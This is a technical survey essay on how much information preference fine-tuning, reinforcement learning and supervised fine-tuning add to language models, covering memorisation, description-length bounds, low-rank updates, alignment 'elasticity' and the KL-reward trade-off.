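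GRPO never trains on the reference answer, but it can store an answer as long as the policy produces it, which explains the 57 bits. The model already got most of these problems right, so around 18 of the 24 answers it sampled for a typical problem would have been correct. Each of those samples contained the full answer, and the reward made that answer more probable.

In a second experiment, the researchers hid secrets among questions about fictitious personnel records. For example, one question asked for a user's code, and the answer was "49". Nothing in the prompt indicated the answer, so the model could know it only by having stored it. SFT stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets. For eight-digit secrets, which carry 26.4 bits each, it stored 4.5 bits when the secret appeared once in the training data, 18.9 when it appeared four times and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times.

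By the same measure, GRPO stored nothing. It never sampled a correct eight-digit secret, so the reward never distinguished the right number from the wrong ones. It occasionally guessed two-digit secrets. For each one that appeared 64 times in the data, the policy produced 1,536 answers, of which between zero and ten were right. GRPO had begun to learn the secrets it happened to guess. The one with ten matches took 0.48 fewer bits to encode than before, while those with no matches took 0.10 fewer. But these secrets still took 8.9 bits on average, more than the 6.6 needed for a uniform guess over two-digit codes, so none of the gain counted as memory.

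Other work on checkable tasks finds traces of training data that don't look like stored answers. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed 64 benchmark problems into 640 GRPO prompts. Tests based on the probability of the reference solutions barely distinguished the problems the model had trained on from those it hadn't, yet the gap between its accuracy on the trained problems and on comparable ones grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise finds that exposure shows up more in how a model behaves on a prompt than in how well it fits a fixed answer.

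Fine-tuning may also store information about the training questions. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics could reproduce some training questions word for word. The probability of certain questions had risen from 10<sup>−11</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup>, so each would take about 20 fewer bits to encode, although the reward did not depend on predicting the question. The researchers have no explanation for this. They measured only training questions, so some of the rise may come from learning the general style of the dataset.

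### Do models memorise preference data?

A model can memorize both the texts in a comparison, which can run to thousands of bits, and the label, which is at most one bit. Most studies have looked at memorization of the texts.

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) measures how much Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, memorised from a set of synthetic Python programs. The model was given the beginning of a training example. The example counted as memorised if the model's continuation differed from the rest of it by at most a tenth, and if a control model that had not trained on the data failed the same test. When the model trained directly on the examples by SFT, it memorised 17.6% of them. When only the reward model saw the examples, and the policy then learned from the reward model's scores, the policy memorised 0.9%.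 For file paths containing invented personal names, the share was 50% with SFT and 0% with the reward model, even though the reward model had learned to score those paths highly. Memorisation of reward-model data was similarly low in a repeat of the test on HH-RLHF.

However, reinforcement learning did not reliably erase earlier memories. Between 43% and 47% of the programs that the model had memorised during SFT remained memorised afterwards. Retention of file paths depended more on the KL penalty. The model reproduced 54.8% of them both before reinforcement learning and after it with a strong penalty, but 12.6% after it with a weak penalty.

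Training a policy directly on preference data puts the texts back into the loss. Pappu and colleagues tried identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method related to DPO that also uses no reward model. Google's Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the programs, about as much as under SFT. But they memorised only 0.6% of the examples with file paths, so direct training does not always lead to this much memorisation. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also inexact because the models were different.

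For DPO, the evidence comes from tests that guess whether a given comparison was in the training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, trained Mistral-7B on answers from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, where the answer with more votes counted as preferred. Their test had an AUC of 0.93 after DPO. After PPO, a reinforcement learning method that used a separate reward model, the AUC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. If the test's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.93 corresponds to about half a bit of information per comparison about whether it was in the training data. This is only weak evidence of how much of the comparison's content the weights hold. The AUC also varies with the task. On film reviews, where the model had to prefer positive ones, it was only 0.56 after DPO.

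*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures memorization of the preference labels. It considers an attacker who has the prompt and both responses, and guesses that the preferred response is the one whose probability rose more during training. After one pass through the data, this guess was right more often on training comparisons than on new ones. The gap, minus the corresponding gap for the original pretrained model, was 9.8 percentage points on HH-RLHF, 7.4 on a dataset of summaries and 9.6 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

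If the attacker is right on 65% of new comparisons, what the model learned about preferences in general supplies roughly 0.07 bits per label. If the attacker is right on 75% of training comparisons, the total is about 0.19 bits per label, and the extra 0.12 bits come from memorization. Over 161,000 labels, that would be about 19,000 bits about individual judgements, including mistaken ones.

Some of this memory may come from SFT rather than DPO. The standard procedure began with SFT on only the preferred responses, which can reveal the labels before DPO starts. The private alternatives, whose advantage was at most 1.2 points, began with SFT on both responses equally. Jiang and colleagues did not report results for standard DPO after this balanced SFT, so the effects of the two stages can't be separated.

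The private method also makes it possible to put a firm limit on the label information in a model's weights. Reversing a label changes a DPO update only along one direction, which the texts determine:

$$v = \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The method of Jiang and colleagues replaces each update with one of two steps along this direction. With probability $e^\epsilon/(1+e^\epsilon)$ it takes the step that matches the true label, and otherwise it takes the other. It sizes the steps so that on average they equal the ordinary DPO update. A smaller $\epsilon$ means more noise. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the step matches the label 62% of the time, so even someone who saw every update could learn at most 0.044 bits per label. Training used each comparison once and the balanced SFT revealed no labels, so the final weights can hold at most 0.044 × 161,000, or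 about 7,000 bits, of information about the HH-RLHF labels. At $\epsilon = 1$ the limit is about 26,000 bits.

Models under this limit still learned a good deal. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ranked 59.4% of unseen comparisons correctly at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 63.6% at $\epsilon = 1$, compared with 64.8% for standard DPO. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the $\epsilon = 0.5$ model beat the model before preference training 74.5% of the time and the standard DPO model 48.7% of the time. Two other models beat standard DPO 40.2% and 42.7% of the time. So for at least one model, a few thousand bits about the labels were enough to produce most of DPO's visible effect. The limit doesn't cover what the model learned from the response texts.

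### A nearly empty store

The adapter in the addition experiment could hold about 4.4 million bits, assuming 2 bits for each of its 2.2 million parameters. The 193 bits that SFT stored about its training examples fill about one part in 23,000 of that capacity, and GRPO's 57 bits fill about one part in 77,000. These fractions leave out what the adapters learned about addition in general, for which there is no total. The roughly 570 bits that SFT stored about the planted eight-digit secrets would fill only about one part in 7,700.

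The same small adapter could also hold all 161,000 preference labels of HH-RLHF 27 times over, at a full bit each. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion parameters has room for about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, which is 500 times what the labels need. Full fine-tuning offers far more room, but the weights already hold what the model learned in pretraining, and new information may overwrite it.

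A lack of capacity therefore can't explain why preference training stores so little. We also can't infer how much it stored from the capacity available. Raising the rank of the adapter on the 2.2-million-parameter model from 1 to 16 adds about 640,000 bits of capacity, but the labels contain no more information than before, and the two adapters could end up behaving the same way.

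## How short a description reproduces the fine-tuned behaviour?

The size of a model or adapter doesn't show how much information training added. Another way to measure this is to find the shortest program that makes the reference model perform as well as the fine-tuned one. Researchers have found some very short programs for mathematics, translation and simple instructions, but there is almost no direct evidence about preference fine-tuning.

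### Turning prompts, data and adapters into programs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe a task $T$ by its inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program $P$ that can use a model's weights $\theta$ then has an average score on the task. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$, given the model, is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

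When the program has no access to $\theta$, the same definition gives $C(T_\delta)$, the length of the shortest program that performs the task. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. It is hard to measure because nobody knows how to write a reasonably short program that solves word problems without a language model.

Experiments can only give an upper bound on the complexity. To prove that a 4,000-bit program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter program. There are about $2^{4000}$ of them, some run forever, and there is no general method for distinguishing these from programs that are just slow. Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute, is the special case in which the task has no input and only one correct output. So finding a short program is firm evidence that a task needs few bits, but failing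 to find one is only weak evidence that it needs many.

The length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a constant that is the same for every task, but a constant of a few thousand bits matters when the whole program is only a few thousand bits long. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python and count the script and any data or weights it loads, but not Python's libraries, which include the software that runs and trains language models.

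There are three kinds of program. Some contain a prompt with a few worked examples, compressed with the model's own predictions, so that text to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits. Others contain training examples, compressed as in prequential coding, and a script that repeats the training run on them. The rest contain a trained LoRA adapter, stored at 16 bits per weight or at a lower precision chosen during training. The length of each program excludes the search that produced it.

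### How performance rises with length

The experiments used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, all taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining. With no adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A script that only runs the unadapted model takes 2,952 bits, so the improvement required about 1,400 more.

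The same model reached 78.4% with about 1.2 million bits, so gaining the last six points made the program 275 times as long. Much longer programs scored hardly any higher. As with the rate-distortion curve for coin tosses, most of the bits go into removing the last errors.

Translation from English to French also needed few bits. With 3,992 bits, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures similarity to reference translations. The models needed far more, slightly over 10 million bits (about 1.25 megabytes), to reach their highest scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case. Their training examples were another model's answers that had passed such checks, so this training was SFT.

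Prompts gave the best results at the shortest description lengths, compressed training data in the middle, and adapters at the longest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried combining a few training examples with a few trained weights, but the combination did not beat the existing curve. They don't know whether that means the curve is close to the true minimum.

They then repeated the measurements on models that had gone through post-training, the stages after pretraining that include SFT and reinforcement learning. The pretrained Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters had needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics (GSM8K) and 25 million bits in instruction following (IFEval). After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference, because post-training had already put into the weights what the program would otherwise have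 had to supply. However, the post-training data included training examples for both benchmarks, so the models had already practised these tasks.

The 10,000 bits measure what was still useful to add after post-training, not how much post-training wrote. Describing post-training itself requires a program that raises the pretrained model to the post-trained model's score, and the search found none for SmolLM3. The best program for the pretrained model reached 58.4% in mathematics, while the post-trained model could reach 82.8%. The only known description of that step is the post-trained weights, which take about 50 billion bits.

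None of these programs used preference comparisons, but the same accounting would work for DPO. A program could contain a set of comparisons and repeat the training run. Most of its length would be text, since two 300-token responses take about 600 bits at 1 bit per token, while the label takes at most 1 bit. If the reference model had written the responses, the program could regenerate them from a random seed and would need to contain only the seed, prompts and labels.

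### Thirteen parameters

The shortest known description of a reinforcement learning result comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Morris and colleagues wanted adapters much smaller than the rank-1 adapters in *LoRA Without Regret*, which have about 3 million parameters.

Their method, TinyLoRA, first breaks each weight matrix $W$ into directions ordered by strength and keeps only the strongest $r$, usually two. The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold these directions and their strengths, and all three come from the frozen weights. Training changes only a short list of numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$, which multiply fixed random matrices $P_1, \dots, P_u$ of size $r \times r$. The change in $W$ is

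$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\,(v_1 P_1 + \dots + v_u P_u)\,V^{\top}.$$

Different matrices in the model can share the same list. If all of them do, the whole model has only $u$ trainable parameters.

GRPO brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 parameters of 16 bits each, a total of 208 bits, or 26 bytes. It reached 95% with 120 parameters. SFT reached only 83% and 84% at these sizes, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match GRPO. GRPO had up to 90,000 bits of reward to learn from, but given the settings and the random seed, the 13 trained parameters determine the final weights, so the weights can hold at most 208 bits of information about the rewards.

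It is less clear how much the 208 bits improved the model, because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's accuracy as 76% in one place and 88.2% in their table of results. Training would have added 15 points to the lower figure or about three to the higher one. The higher figure comes from another team's work, so a different prompt format may explain the gap. If 88.2% is right, SFT with 13 parameters made the model worse.

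The benefit of a larger update is clearer on harder problems. Morris and colleagues trained the model on 8,523 difficult problems and compared updates of different sizes.

| Test | Untrained | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| MATH500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7% | 27.1% | 37.1% | 38.6% |
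| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Average | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87%. On Minerva Math, training 13 parameters produced only about a tenth of the improvement. Smaller models needed more trained parameters. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 got less than a third of its possible improvement from training 16 parameters. A version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics also got less than a third, even when 196 parameters were trained.

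Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same performance. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case a few bits could be enough to bring out answers or methods it had already learned.

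### What the 26 bytes leave out

A complete program would also need the code that applies the update. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count every script as at least 2,080 bits, so the code would be at least ten times as long as the 13 numbers.

The count also omits the fixed random matrices, but a random number generator can reproduce them from a seed of perhaps 64 bits. Storing them directly would take about 163,000 bits if each of the 196 adapted matrices in the model has its own set of 13 two-by-two matrices, which makes about 10,000 numbers in total. The random matrices contain no information about mathematics, because nobody chose them to suit the task. If someone tried a million seeds and kept the best, that choice would add only 20 bits.

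The same reasoning applies to the search for good settings. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each update size and kept the best, a choice that takes less than 3 bits to specify. They also compared ranks and ways of sharing parameters. Picking one configuration out of 1,000 would take 10 bits. The search therefore uses a lot of computation but adds few bits to the description. It may also make the result look slightly better than it is, since choosing the best of several runs tends to favour those that were lucky on the test.

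The largest thing by far that the 208 bits leave out is the model itself. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already has the knowledge it needs and that training mainly changes its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions, which is known to help in mathematics. Thirteen numbers could be enough to move a model towards longer solutions but not to teach it arithmetic. The 208 bits measure the information needed to change this particular model, just as "Always be polite." is a sufficient description only for a model that can already interpret the sentence.

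The rewards came from a program that checked answers, and Morris and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to fields such as creative writing. Learning a preference for a certain tone might take even fewer than 13 parameters, since a single direction could control it, while learning from a reward model that combines dozens of considerations might take many more. Their experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

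### One bit per weight

Compressing the weight changes made by fine-tuning gives a much larger number. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and keeps only the sign of each difference. It also gives each matrix one scaling factor, initially the average size of that matrix's changes. It then adjusts these factors so that the compressed model's outputs match the fine-tuned model's on 800 short passages of ordinary web text.

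The method worked on models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training to handle longer texts. Llama 2-7B Chat, whose training included human feedback, scored 6.56 out of 10 on the conversation test MT-Bench before compression and 6.47 after it. Its score on the maths test GSM8K fell from 22.7% to 20.2%. The subtitle's claim that a fine-tune may be worth only one bit refers to one bit per weight. For Llama 2-7B, the compressed difference takes 1.24 gigabytes, or about 10 billion bits.

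One-bit compression gives a valid but very loose upper bound on the description length. It stores a sign for every weight, including weights whose changes were accidents of the order of the training data and had no effect on behaviour. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that sending the training data and repeating the training takes fewer bits. Their largest fine-tuning dataset takes about 30 million bits, whereas one bit for each of SmolLM3's 3 billion weights takes 3 billion, a hundred times as many. Their comparison shows that one-bit compression overstates the information added by fine-tuning, although they write that it understates it. The gap would be wider for preference labels, since a million comparisons have at most a million bits of labels.

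The 10 billion bits also cover all the training done after pretraining. Liu and colleagues measured the difference between Llama 2-7B Chat and its base model, so the figure doesn't separate preference training from SFT.

### Low-rank updates and DPO

Another way to shorten an update is to keep only its strongest directions. One can write the change in a weight matrix as a sum

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots,$$

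in which the strengths $\sigma_i$ decrease. The number of terms is the rank. If a few terms reproduced the fine-tuned behaviour, the rest would be unnecessary.

This failed for Llama 2-7B Chat. When Liu and colleagues kept 128 directions in each matrix, which takes as much memory as the signs do, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 11.8%, below the base model's 13.6%. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives the opposite result. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the first direction in each matrix and scaled it up to the size of the whole update. The resulting models had on average 99% of the accuracy of the fully trained ones. This ratio includes accuracy the models had before training. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a reduced model that scored 79% would have 99% of the fully trained model's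 accuracy but 95% of the gain.

Cai and colleagues did not find this pattern in SFT or in distillation, where a model learns to imitate another model. Both needed more directions before performance improved. The reinforcement learning result may therefore not carry over to DPO, which, like SFT, trains on fixed responses.

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds that the first direction of the weight update accounts for most of the improvement, even though the other directions together make up most of the update.

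Even a single direction per matrix takes about 3 million numbers for a model with 8 billion parameters, or 48 million bits at 16 bits each. *MetaSteer* (2026) gives a much simpler description, in which DPO approximately adds one fixed vector to the model's final internal state. For two candidate next tokens, the difference in log-probability is exactly the dot product of that state with a fixed vector for that pair, so moving the state along the vector favours the preferred token. If one shift were enough for all prompts, a model with states of 4,096 numbers would need only about 65,000 bits. But extending the result from one pair of tokens to all prompts relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes.

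Other measurements suggest that DPO updates are not especially simple. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares adapters trained on mathematics by several methods. The DPO update was much smaller than the SFT update and had a higher rank. The two pointed in almost unrelated directions, 74 to 89 degrees apart. DPO used a tenth of SFT's learning rate and about a fortieth of its data, which alone may explain why its update was smaller.

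A more basic reason for caution is that different measures of rank give conflicting results for the same update, as Altaf (2026) reports in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. After DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 96.6% of the update's directions had at least 1% of the strength of the strongest one, compared with 99.6% for random noise, so by this count the update looks almost random. Stable rank, which divides the total squared strength of all directions by the squared strength of the strongest one, was 5.3% of the maximum for DPO and 43.6% for noise, so by this measure the update is highly concentrated. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones.

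Altaf then swapped half of the preference labels at random, which left nothing to learn about preferences. The stable rank was 5.5%, almost the same as with the real labels. Training on Wikipedia text with the words shuffled gave an even more concentrated update, at 4.2%. The rank of an update therefore doesn't show how much information about preferences it contains, or whether it contains any. The update's directions did differ between real and swapped labels, so the information was in those directions rather than in how concentrated the update was. Altaf tested DPO on only one small model, at a modest preference strength.

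The same problem affects measurements of the full weights. *GRRR* (2026) reports that the step from SFT to DPO hardly changed the strengths of the directions in the weight matrices of three 7-billion-parameter models. DPO may still have changed something important. Altaf found that adding random noise of the same size as a fine-tuning update left a related measure, the effective rank of the weights, almost unchanged, even in a case where the noise cut accuracy on GSM8K from 60% to 5%.

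### Does a short description mean a shallow change?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis* in 2023. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of its existing formats to use with people. They had trained a pretrained model to follow instructions well with only 1,000 examples. Supporters also point to how few parameters fine-tuning needs, to prompts that replace fine-tuning, and to comparisons of which tokens fine-tuning changes.

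Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat the first three kinds of evidence as ways to write short programs. Their version of the hypothesis is that many useful tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but a long one otherwise. A prompt, a handful of training examples and a tiny adapter then support the same claim, and their lengths can be compared.

Critics argue that if a model already had an ability, a few examples should be enough to bring all of it out, yet performance often keeps improving with more fine-tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues found such improvement on many tasks, and Lambert makes a similar point. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the number of bits depends on the target performance. Reaching 72% on GSM8K can take only a few thousand bits, even if reaching 95% requires vastly more.

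Chen and colleagues tried to separate superficial knowledge from the rest by retraining only a model's output layer. Retraining that layer was not enough for mathematical reasoning, so they concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning is more than superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the same method on Olmo 3 and found that its programs were neither short nor accurate, so its failure doesn't rule out a short program. They also see no reason to call knowledge superficial only when a single layer can read it out.

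These replies work partly because the restated hypothesis is weaker than the original. It requires only that many such tasks exist, so finding a task that needs a long program can't refute it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial. Their curves describe the disagreement more exactly, but the critics could accept every point on them and still say the hypothesis is wrong about the highest scores.

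A short description can reproduce a large change in behaviour, as the one-line rule that makes a model polite shows. If a short description is enough, the model already had most of what the new behaviour requires, so it may have been able to behave very differently before fine-tuning.

Small adapters may still tend to keep a policy close to its reference model in practice. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on reasoning tasks, in short runs without a KL penalty, and found that models with higher-rank adapters diverged more from the reference. They also derived an upper limit on the divergence that grows with rank, but only for a single-layer network with a given learning rate and number of steps. Neither result connects divergence to bits in general. For example, multiplying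 every number in an adapter by ten can move the policy much further, but specifying that change takes only a few bits.

### Do aligned models revert?

"Shallow" can also mean easy to undo, which is somewhat related to description length. If training adds a fixed update to the weights, subtracting that update restores the original model, so the reversal takes about as few bits to describe as the update. Easy reversal would therefore be evidence that a change was simple, but a simple change can still alter every response the model gives.

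In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim, based on data compression, that further training damages alignment far more than it damages what a model learned in pretraining, so aligned models tend to return to their earlier behaviour. They call this tendency *elasticity* and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force.

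In their theory, a model is a single code for all the data it has ever seen. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new data. The ratio $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ is large, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$ is small. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

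where $\Theta$ means that the two sides are of the same order of magnitude. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data changes roughly 10,000 times as fast when new data arrive.

The derivation has several weaknesses. It assumes that the datasets are independent and that text probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed distribution in each, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. It also treats the model as if it had learned from all the data at once, in proportion to their size, whereas real training is sequential and the most recent data can have far more influence than their share. Ji and colleagues' interpretation also conflicts with their definition of $\gamma$ as a constant minus the code length. They prove that $\gamma$ rises as new data arrive, which means that the codes for both datasets get shorter,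 but they interpret the rise as worse compression. The theorem supports a difference in sensitivity between the two datasets better than it supports a return to pretraining.

The experiments don't depend on the proof. In one, Ji and colleagues saved several checkpoints during SFT and collected responses from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' responses, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some differences were tiny. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that models resist alignment. Another possible explanation is that the earlier checkpoints' responses were easier to predict.

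In the other experiment, the researchers trained models towards one kind of behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews, and then towards its opposite with fewer examples. Models with more of the first training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. It also appeared when they trained on negative reviews first.

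The higher starting point could explain part of the faster decline, since a model at 95% has further to fall than one at 70%. The scores also measure how positive or safe the responses were, not how close the model was to its pretrained version. A model that learns the opposite behaviour can therefore get the same score as one that returns to its old behaviour. A direct test would measure the KL divergence from the pretrained model during the new training.

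Ji and colleagues used SFT for alignment in these experiments. They used DPO only in a supplementary test on film reviews, to reverse what the model had learned from SFT. The test shows that preference training can undo imitation, but it doesn't show how easily later training undoes preferences learned through DPO.

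## How much reward does each unit of divergence buy?

During preference training, developers limit the new policy's KL divergence from the reference model, not the length of the shortest program that would reproduce the policy. They accept some divergence because it brings a higher reward. A short calculation gives the maximum reward at each level of divergence, but real training usually gets less.

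### The best policy for a given divergence

To find the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective for a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective shows that for any policy $\pi$,

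$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero if $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. DPO is derived from this result. A response that the reference model never gives also has zero probability under $\pi^*$, however high its reward.

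Fine-tuning starts from the model that is polite half of the time, and a polite response earns a reward of 1 and a blunt one 0. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy is polite 73% of the time and diverges from the reference by 0.16 bits. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is polite 88% of the time and diverges by 0.47 bits, and with $\beta = 0.2$, 99.3% of the time and by 0.94 bits. The second half-bit of divergence therefore adds much less reward than the first. At the optimum, one more nat of divergence adds roughly $\beta$ to the expected reward.

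No policy with the same divergence as $\pi^*$ can have a higher expected reward, because it would then do better than $\pi^*$ on the penalised objective. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, also prove the converse, that the best policy within any fixed KL budget is optimal for some value of the penalty. Setting a budget and setting a penalty are therefore two ways to choose a point on the same curve of reward against divergence.

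### How far the rate-distortion analogy goes

This curve resembles a rate-distortion curve. Arumugam and Van Roy, in *Deciding What to Model*, give the general definition: for a source $X$, a copy $Z$ and a measure of error $d$, the rate is the least mutual information that keeps the average error within a limit $D$,

$$R(D) = \min_{\mathbb{E}[d(X,Z)] \le D} I(X;Z).$$

The best encoder gives each copy a probability proportional to $p(z)\,e^{-\lambda d(x,z)}$, where $p(z)$ is how often it produces that copy overall and $\lambda$ sets how heavily errors are penalized. This has the same form as $\pi^*$ if we treat reward as negative error and $1/\beta$ as $\lambda$. In the politeness example, a policy that is blunt 12% of the time diverges by 0.47 bits, the same number of bits per toss needed to describe fair coin tosses with 12% errors.

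But divergence and mutual information measure different things. The policy that is polite 88% of the time is equally likely to be polite on every prompt, so knowing the prompt doesn't help predict whether the response will be polite. The mutual information between prompt and politeness is therefore zero, although the divergence is 0.47 bits. Suppose instead that half of the prompts call for a polite response and half for a blunt one, and that the policy gives the right kind 88% of the time. The divergence is again 0.47 bits, but the mutual information is now 0.47 bits too.

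A single identity covers both cases. If the reference is one fixed distribution $q$ for all prompts, and $\bar\pi$ is the policy's average over prompts, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q)\big] = I(X;Y) + D_{\text{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,q).$$

*Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) shows that the divergence is at least as large as the mutual information. The two are equal only when the reference is the average policy. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) shows that if training optimizes the reference $q$ as well as the policy, the optimal $q$ is the average policy. The penalty then equals the mutual information, and the problem becomes a true rate-distortion problem.

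Ordinary preference training doesn't satisfy this condition, because its reference model already gives different answers to different prompts. A policy identical to the reference has zero divergence, yet its responses carry a lot of information about the prompts. The divergence is therefore not an upper limit on the mutual information between prompts and responses.

The divergence does limit how much a response reveals, on average, about the feedback used to train the policy. If we draw many possible sets of feedback and train a policy on each, the average divergence is at least the mutual information between the feedback and a response, given the prompt. This follows from the same identity, applied to the feedback in place of the prompt. If the divergence averages 2 bits per response, one response reveals at most 2 bits about the feedback, on average.

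### Why reward grows with the square root

Suppose that the rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying that curve by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives another bell curve of the same width, with a mean higher by $\sigma^2/\beta$. The KL divergence between two such curves is the squared shift divided by $2\sigma^2$, or $K = \sigma^2/2\beta^2$ nats. Eliminating $\beta$ leaves

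$$\text{gain in reward} = \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

The first nat raises the average reward by 1.41 standard deviations, and raising it by another 1.41 takes three more nats. For small divergences, most other reward distributions give nearly the same result, because the gain is proportional to the change in the probabilities and the divergence is proportional to the square of that change. In the politeness example, where $\sigma$ is 0.5, the formula predicts a gain of 0.24 at 0.16 bits, and the true gain is 0.23. At one bit it predicts 0.59, but the true gain is 0.50 because the probability of a polite response can't exceed 1.

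Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof that with normally distributed rewards no policy of any kind can do better. It uses an inequality that holds for every $t > 0$:

$$t \cdot \text{gain} \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{t(r-\mu)}\big] = K + \tfrac12 t^2\sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward before training. Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives the ceiling $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The proof needs rewards whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, which the errors of a reward model may not satisfy.

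### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* can come close to this ceiling without any training. The reference model generates $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

To find the divergence, let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single sample, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of $n$ samples falls below $u$ only if all of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $n u^{n-1}$. This is also the factor by which selection changes a response's probability. Averaging its logarithm gives

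$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing the best of $n = 16$ samples gives a divergence of 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. This is less than the 4 bits needed to record which sample was chosen, because selection multiplies the probability of only the very best responses by the full factor of 16.

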